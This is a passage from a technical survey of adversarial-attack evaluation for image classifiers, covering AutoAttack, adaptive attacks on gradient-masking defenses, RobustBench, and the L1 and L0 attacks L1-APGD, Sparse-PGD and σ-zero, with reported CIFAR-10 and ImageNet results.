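That defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the k largest, which makes the logits jump. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the loss as roughly constant over very small regions, with abrupt changes between them. The gradient describes only the region around the current image, so it is a poor guide to the loss further away, as the defense's inventors intended.

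Croce and Hein tested a network that classified 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples. APGD reduced the network's accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

AutoAttack therefore showed that the defense was weak but still overstated its robustness. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. *On Adaptive Attacks* tested another adversarially trained network with the same defense. At each step, the researchers averaged gradients from 20,000 random points near the current image, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They concluded that the defense had made adversarial training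 less effective.

### Random classifiers and "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Some defenses add random noise or random transformations to the image each time they classify it. The gradient then differs from one calculation to the next, and a step that helps under one random draw may hurt under another. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes the gradient several times at the same point, with a fresh random draw each time, and follows the average:

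average gradient = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(x, rᵢ),

where L(x, rᵢ) is the loss on image x under the i-th random draw.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to test nine randomised settings. In three, they averaged 20 gradients per APGD step, used untargeted losses and left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a little noise can undo them. In the other six, randomness had little effect on the classifier, so they did not average gradients. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine settings, and by more than 10 points in seven. Cross-entropy worked best here. An adversarial example has to keep working under further random draws, so it helps to keep lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the first error.

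A 2024 defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how much such changes can matter. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and passes the copies through a network that produces logits at several layers. A component called CrossMax then adjusts the logits so that no single layer or class dominates, and takes each class's third-highest adjusted score across the layers. A small change to the image can alter which layer supplies that score, and this probably contributes to the gradient masking.

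Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), including Croce and Hein, re-tested the defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps was more effective, leaving 54.0%, probably because the extra steps helped compensate for the defense's randomness.

The researchers then adapted APGD. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average in a copy of the classifier, searched for adversarial examples on this copy, and tested them on the real defense. They also averaged 100 gradients at each step. These two changes reduced accuracy to 16.4%. Starting with a larger ε and shrinking it during the run brought accuracy down to 15.3%, and using 1,000 steps in total brought it down to 13.8%. When they combined this attack with a similarly adapted PGD attack and kept the better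 result for each image, accuracy fell to 10.9%.

For the PGD version, the researchers reported the effect of each change separately. Replacing CrossMax alone reduced accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%, and then averaging the gradients reduced it to 27.5%. Percentages from a sample of 100 images are imprecise, but a drop of almost 50 points is far too large to be sampling error.

Adaptive attacks can also give wrong results. An earlier version of this re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

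### When the attack has the wrong goal

AutoAttack can also fail on a classifier with no randomness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies defenses that give every real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has twenty logits. Training steers adversarial examples of a cat, for example, into the "dummy cat" class, and the finished classifier reports "dummy cat" as "cat".

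An attack that only tries to make some other logit exceed the cat logit will often raise the dummy-cat logit, since training has made this the easiest way to succeed. The image then meets the attack's criterion for misclassification, but the classifier still outputs "cat". To cause a real error, the attack has to make a third logit exceed both the cat and the dummy-cat logits.

DAWA therefore pushes down both logits and puts more weight on whichever is higher. On one such CIFAR-10 defense, AutoAttack left 58.61% accuracy, while 100 steps of DAWA left 32.01% and a longer version, with 1,000 steps and targeted runs, left 29.52%. Across six defended networks, accuracy was 10 to 29 points higher under AutoAttack than under the longer version. On the first of these networks, DAWA took only three steps to bring accuracy below AutoAttack's final result. A better step-size rule would not have fixed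 this, because the loss itself rewarded the wrong outcome.

### A minimal test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defense, and explicitly did not claim that it was the ultimate attack. The cases above are consistent with that position, and are evidence against treating a high AutoAttack score as proof of robustness. Zhang and colleagues also say that running a standard tool such as AutoAttack is not sufficient.

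*On Adaptive Attacks* takes the stronger position that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It broke all thirteen defenses it examined, but found that no single strategy would have worked on every one. A fixed set of attacks is certainly easy to defeat on purpose. For example, one could take a network on which Square Attack does badly and add a component that makes the gradients useless to AutoAttack's other three attacks.

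Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard and model collection, reply that a standard test can be accurate in most cases if it is limited to suitable defenses. They accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The restriction is sensible because most of the strongest defenses rely on adversarial training, which changes a network's weights without adding any unusual component. It would exclude "Ensemble everything everywhere", which uses randomness, but not obviously the dummy-class defenses.

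RobustBench uses the full AutoAttack as its standard evaluation but also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Its leaderboard lists AutoAttack accuracy and the best known robust accuracy in separate columns, ranks defenses by the best known accuracy, and marks entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable. AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks for such cases since September 2021.

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ attacks listed 99 networks, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. The two figures were identical for 83 networks and differed by at most 0.13 points for another 11. This is encouraging, although identical figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The other five differed by between 0.4 and 11 points. The largest gap was for k-winners-take-all, where more restarts of Square Attack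 helped lower accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Some of these gaps change the conclusion about a defense. MeanSparse, for example, is a component that researchers add to adversarially trained networks. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. With MeanSparse added, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, an apparent improvement of 1.6 points. But when testers ran APGD and replaced MeanSparse with a smoother function for the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The same reversal occurs with a second CIFAR-10 network and with one on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The original CIFAR-100 network has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, and the MeanSparse version drops from 44.78% to 42.25%.

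## How was Auto-PGD extended to L1 and sparse perturbations?

The 2020 version of APGD works only under L∞ and L2 limits. Researchers had already built versions of PGD for L1, but other kinds of attack did better. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, trace much of this weakness to the rule that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, which the older versions handled only approximately. Their replacement is L1-APGD.

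### Why the pixel limits matter more under L1

The pixel limits apply to every attack on images, but they matter less when each value can change only slightly. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, they affect only very dark or very bright values. For L1, Croce and Hein use ε = 12, which on its own would let an attack raise a single pixel value by 12, even though no value can rise by more than 1. The pixel limits therefore exclude much of the L1 ball, the set of all changes with an L1 size of at most ε.

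Older versions of L1-PGD projected the proposed point to the nearest point in the L1 ball, then clipped every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. This always gives an allowed point, but often not the one nearest to the proposed point.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, x = (0.9, 0.5), with ε = 0.5, and a gradient step proposes the point (1.9, 0.9), changing the pixels by 1.0 and 0.4. Projecting onto the L1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε. Here that amount is 0.5, so the changes become 0.5 and 0, and the point becomes (1.4, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.5). The final change is only 0.1, so the attack has wasted 0.4 of its budget on an increase that clipping removed.

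The exact projection applies both limits together. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so its change counts as 0.1 from the start. Adding the second change of 0.4 gives 0.5, which equals the budget, so neither change needs to shrink. The result is (1.0, 0.9).

In general, let u be the proposed point and γᵢ the room that pixel value i has in the direction it is moving. The exact projection changes that value by

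max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)),

where λ is the smallest non-negative number that keeps the total within ε. An algorithm can find λ by sorting, which takes about as long as projecting onto the L1 ball alone.

Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut never uses more of the budget than the exact projection. In simulations, the shortcut landed far inside the L1 ball when a step changed fewer than about 50 pixel values, which made some parts of the allowed set hard to reach. In their comparison on two networks, the exact projection helped L1-APGD considerably and the older attacks slightly.

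### How many pixel values should a step change?

Under an L1 limit alone, the steepest step puts the whole budget ε on the one pixel value with the largest gradient. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that value soon reaches a limit, and the rest of the budget goes to the value with the next-largest gradient, and so on. If pixel values are random, each can change by 0.5 on average before reaching a limit, so the steepest step changes roughly 2ε values. For ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculated an average of 24.7.

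SLIDE, an older L1-PGD attack by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, already changed several values at each step. By default, it changes 1% of an image's values, or about 31 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein tried five percentages on 12 networks. The default worked best on eight, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A tester therefore has the same trouble choosing this percentage under L1 as choosing a step size under L∞.

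### The rules of L1-APGD

L1-APGD adjusts the step size η and the number t of pixel values that each step changes. A step moves the t values with the largest gradients by η/t each, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and then applies the exact projection. Checkpoints come every 4% of the iteration budget, which is every four iterations in a run of 100.

At the start, t is a fifth of all pixel values, about 614 on CIFAR-10. At each checkpoint, L1-APGD counts how many values differ between the best point so far and the original image, and divides this count by 1.5 to get the new t. For example, if the best point differs in 600 values, the next steps change 400.

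The step size η starts at ε. If t has fallen by more than 5% since the last checkpoint, L1-APGD resets η to ε and continues from the best point found. Otherwise it divides η by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Croce and Hein reason that sparser steps can reach new parts of the allowed set, where large steps are useful. When t stops falling, the step size is probably too large to make further progress.

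Changing only 2ε values per step from the start, as the theory suggests, would be too slow for a run of 100 iterations. By the end of a run, the number of values changed per step, t, was on the order of 2ε on average, although none of the rules requires this.

The next table shows which parts of the 2020 algorithm changed.

| | APGD for L∞ and L2 | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of checkpoints | Shrinks from 22% to 6% of the budget | Always 4% of the budget |
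| What it checks | Progress in the loss | Whether t is falling |
| Step size | Starts at 2ε and can only halve | Starts at ε, shrinks by a factor of 1.5 or resets to ε |
| Return to the best point | When the step size halves | When the step size is at ε after a checkpoint |
| Momentum | Yes | No |

Like Auto-PGD, L1-APGD explores first and refines later, on a schedule that depends on the number of iterations, which is still the only setting the user chooses.

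L1-APGD can optionally begin its search in a larger region than the attack allows. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in an L1 ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε, projecting its result into the smaller ball whenever the radius shrinks. The points with the highest loss probably lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, and an attack may need many steps to find them. In a larger ball, the same points lie in the interior and are easier to approach. Croce and Hein use this version to test classifiers and the simpler version, which stays in the allowed set, for adversarial training.

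### Results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein first tested L1-APGD with cross-entropy loss on 12 networks, using 1,000 images and ε = 12. They ran it and the competing gradient-based attacks for 100 iterations each, except for one competing attack that kept its default of 900. L1-APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on 11 of the networks, and on those 11 it also beat the best of the five SLIDE settings.

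L1-APGD's lead over the next-best attack depended on how the network was trained. It was only 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four networks trained to resist L1 changes, alone or along with other kinds, and 3.8 to 5.3 points on seven others. The lead was therefore smallest on the networks whose L1 robustness a tester is most likely to care about.

L1-AutoAttack, the L1 counterpart of AutoAttack, combines five runs of L1-APGD on cross-entropy, five on the targeted DLR loss, the L1 version of FAB, and an adapted Square Attack. Clipping Square Attack's changes worked badly under L1, so Croce and Hein triple each candidate change and then apply the exact projection.

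For comparison, they pooled the successes of five other attacks. L1-AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the pool on seven networks and the same on one. On the other four, its robust accuracy was higher by at most 0.7 points. It used less than half as much computation as the pool. At ε = 8, it matched or beat the pool on every network.

The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 12 for five of the networks.

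| Network trained to resist | Best rival, low budget | L1-APGD, 100 iterations | Five attacks pooled | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 changes | 62.4% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| L∞, L2 and L1 changes | 51.8% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| L2 changes | 32.3% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| L∞ changes | 18.4% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| L∞ changes, using k-winners-take-all | 33.3% | 41.4% | 20.2% | 16.9% |

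The last row shows the only network on which another attack beat L1-APGD. The network uses k-winners-take-all, the gradient-masking defense that Square Attack had already exposed under L∞. Its accuracy was 79.4% on unaltered images and stayed above 70% under three of the gradient attacks, but fell to 20.2% under Square Attack. An L1 test therefore also needs an attack that works without gradients.

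L1-APGD also ranked near the top in the AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues. It scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, second to the 93.2% of PDPGD, an attack by Matyasko and Chau. On ImageNet, it came first with 98% to PDPGD's 97.3%, but took about three times as long. Targeting several classes lowered its score to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 94.8% on ImageNet, unlike under L∞.

### Adversarial training with L1-APGD

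Croce and Hein also trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from ten-step L1-APGD. It classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at ε = 12 was 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the next-best network, which was trained against several norms at once. The 60.3% is a slight overestimate, since accuracy under the five pooled attacks was 59.7%. Croce and Hein suspect the network had adapted a little to the attack used in its training.

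Earlier attempts at L1 training had often failed. When Croce and Hein trained a network with ten-step SLIDE at its default setting, it seemed to learn well until around training iteration 4,000. Its accuracy under 100-step L1-APGD then fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under ten-step SLIDE stayed high. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a classifier learns to resist the attack used in training but not others.

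According to Croce and Hein, the collapse happens because ordinary L1-PGD always changes a similar number of pixel values, so the network never trains on the rest of the allowed set. L1-APGD varies this number. They did not test this explanation, and one of their results fits it poorly. SLIDE with a fixed setting of 5% avoided the collapse, although its final robust accuracy was only about 50%. A lack of variation therefore cannot be enough to cause the collapse, which may instead happen because the training examples are too sparse. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, cite a later study that also attributes the collapse to overfitting to sparse changes.

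More recent work combines L1 training with other norms. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ten-step APGD to train CIFAR-10 networks under different limits. The table gives their results for a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating a network's weights.

| APGD limits used in training | Robust accuracy, L∞ (ε = 8/255) | Robust accuracy, L1 (ε = 12) |
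|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 45.81% | 8.05% |
| L1 only | 17.10% | 53.05% |
| L∞ and L1 | 40.84% | 52.15% |

Training against L∞ alone gave almost no protection against L1 changes. Adding L1 examples lowered L∞ accuracy by about five points and raised L1 accuracy by 44 points.

Training with APGD can still fail late. On a much larger network trained against both norms with Muon, a newer method of updating weights, L1 accuracy fell from 47.68% at the best point in training to 11.10% at the end. L∞ accuracy fell by only about two points, so someone who tested only L∞ could easily have missed the failure.

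### From L1 to L0

An L1 limit favours sparse changes but does not guarantee them. With ε = 12, an attack could change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about one brightness level each. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) cite evidence that L1-AutoAttack fools some classifiers with non-sparse changes that SLIDE cannot find.

The algorithm also affects sparsity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares L1-APGD with an attack that uses a different optimisation method and a norm very close to L1. On most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixel values.

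An L0 limit directly controls the number of changes. This suits physical attacks such as stickers on road signs, which can alter a small area by any amount. But the allowed set is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed points can leave the set. If an attack may change only one of two pixels, the changes (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.2, 0.2), is not allowed because it changes both pixels.

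This causes trouble for PGD. To project onto the L0 set, an attack keeps the largest changes and resets the rest to zero. A gradient step that spreads small improvements over many pixels may therefore lose most of them, and the attack can get stuck with a poor choice of pixels.

### Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, deals with this by separating where to change the image from how much to change it. It writes the change as

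δ = p · m,

multiplied entry by entry. The magnitudes p say how much each pixel would change, and the mask m is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest. The L0 limit applies only to the mask. The magnitudes need only keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, so Sparse-PGD updates them with ordinary sign-of-gradient steps, as under L∞.

A mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually, so Sparse-PGD keeps a continuous score for every pixel. It updates these scores by gradient ascent and selects the highest-scoring pixels. The selection step has no useful gradient, so the attack leaves it out when computing the scores' gradient. If the attack has not succeeded and the selected pixels stay the same for three iterations in a row, it draws new random scores.

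Sparse-PGD has two versions. One updates the magnitudes of only the selected pixels, which is good for refining a promising choice of pixels. The other updates the magnitudes of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful magnitude when the attack selects it.

Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, a black-box attack based on random search. Each attack has up to 10,000 iterations and is run only on images that the earlier attacks did not break.

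Despite its name, Sparse-AutoAttack contains almost nothing specific to APGD. Zhong and Liu found that adaptive step sizes, momentum and the DLR loss did not help under L0, so they use fixed step sizes and cross-entropy. Adaptive step sizes probably did not help because success under L0 depends mostly on choosing the right pixels, which APGD's step-size rule does not address. Zhong and Liu also found that targeted runs were weaker than untargeted ones with the same total computation.

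The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result for the better of the two versions.

| Network trained to resist | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ changes | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| L2 changes | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| L1 changes, using L1-APGD | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
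| L0 changes, using Sparse-PGD | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training with L1-APGD gave some protection against L0 changes, but training with Sparse-PGD gave far more. Testing the Sparse-PGD-trained network with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by 20 points. Zhong and Liu attribute the overestimate to gradient masking, which they found to be common under L0 limits.

### σ-zero and AttackBench's L0 ranking

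*σ-zero* (2024) describes another L0 attack, also called σ-zero, that tries to change as few pixel values as possible. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation so that it can use gradients to reduce the count. The attack alternates between searching for an adversarial example and making the perturbation it has found sparser.

AttackBench ranked σ-zero first under L0 on both datasets, with scores of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 85.3%. Some of the researchers behind AttackBench also created σ-zero, so this ranking is less independent than the favourable results for APGD. The ranking covers five L0 attacks but not Sparse-PGD, so it does not show whether σ-zero or Sparse-PGD is stronger.

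Cinà and colleagues list σ-zero among the top attacks with a changing step size, so Zhong and Liu's negative result does not mean that adaptive steps are useless under L0 in general.

### Faster training against L0 changes

Training with Sparse-PGD normally takes 20 attack steps per network update. When Zhong and colleagues used only one, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with basic adversarial training. With a variant that also rewards consistent predictions on unaltered and attacked images, it fell from 61.7% to 31.0%.

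To find the cause, they scaled down the one-step attack's changes by various amounts. On one collapsed network, no scaling brought accuracy below 69%, although Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The one-step attack was evidently choosing the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of its changes could not fix the training.

Their remedy makes the training loss smoother by using soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, and by including the loss on unaltered images. With random noise also added, one-step training reached 63.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack in 50 minutes. Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% but took almost five and a half hours.
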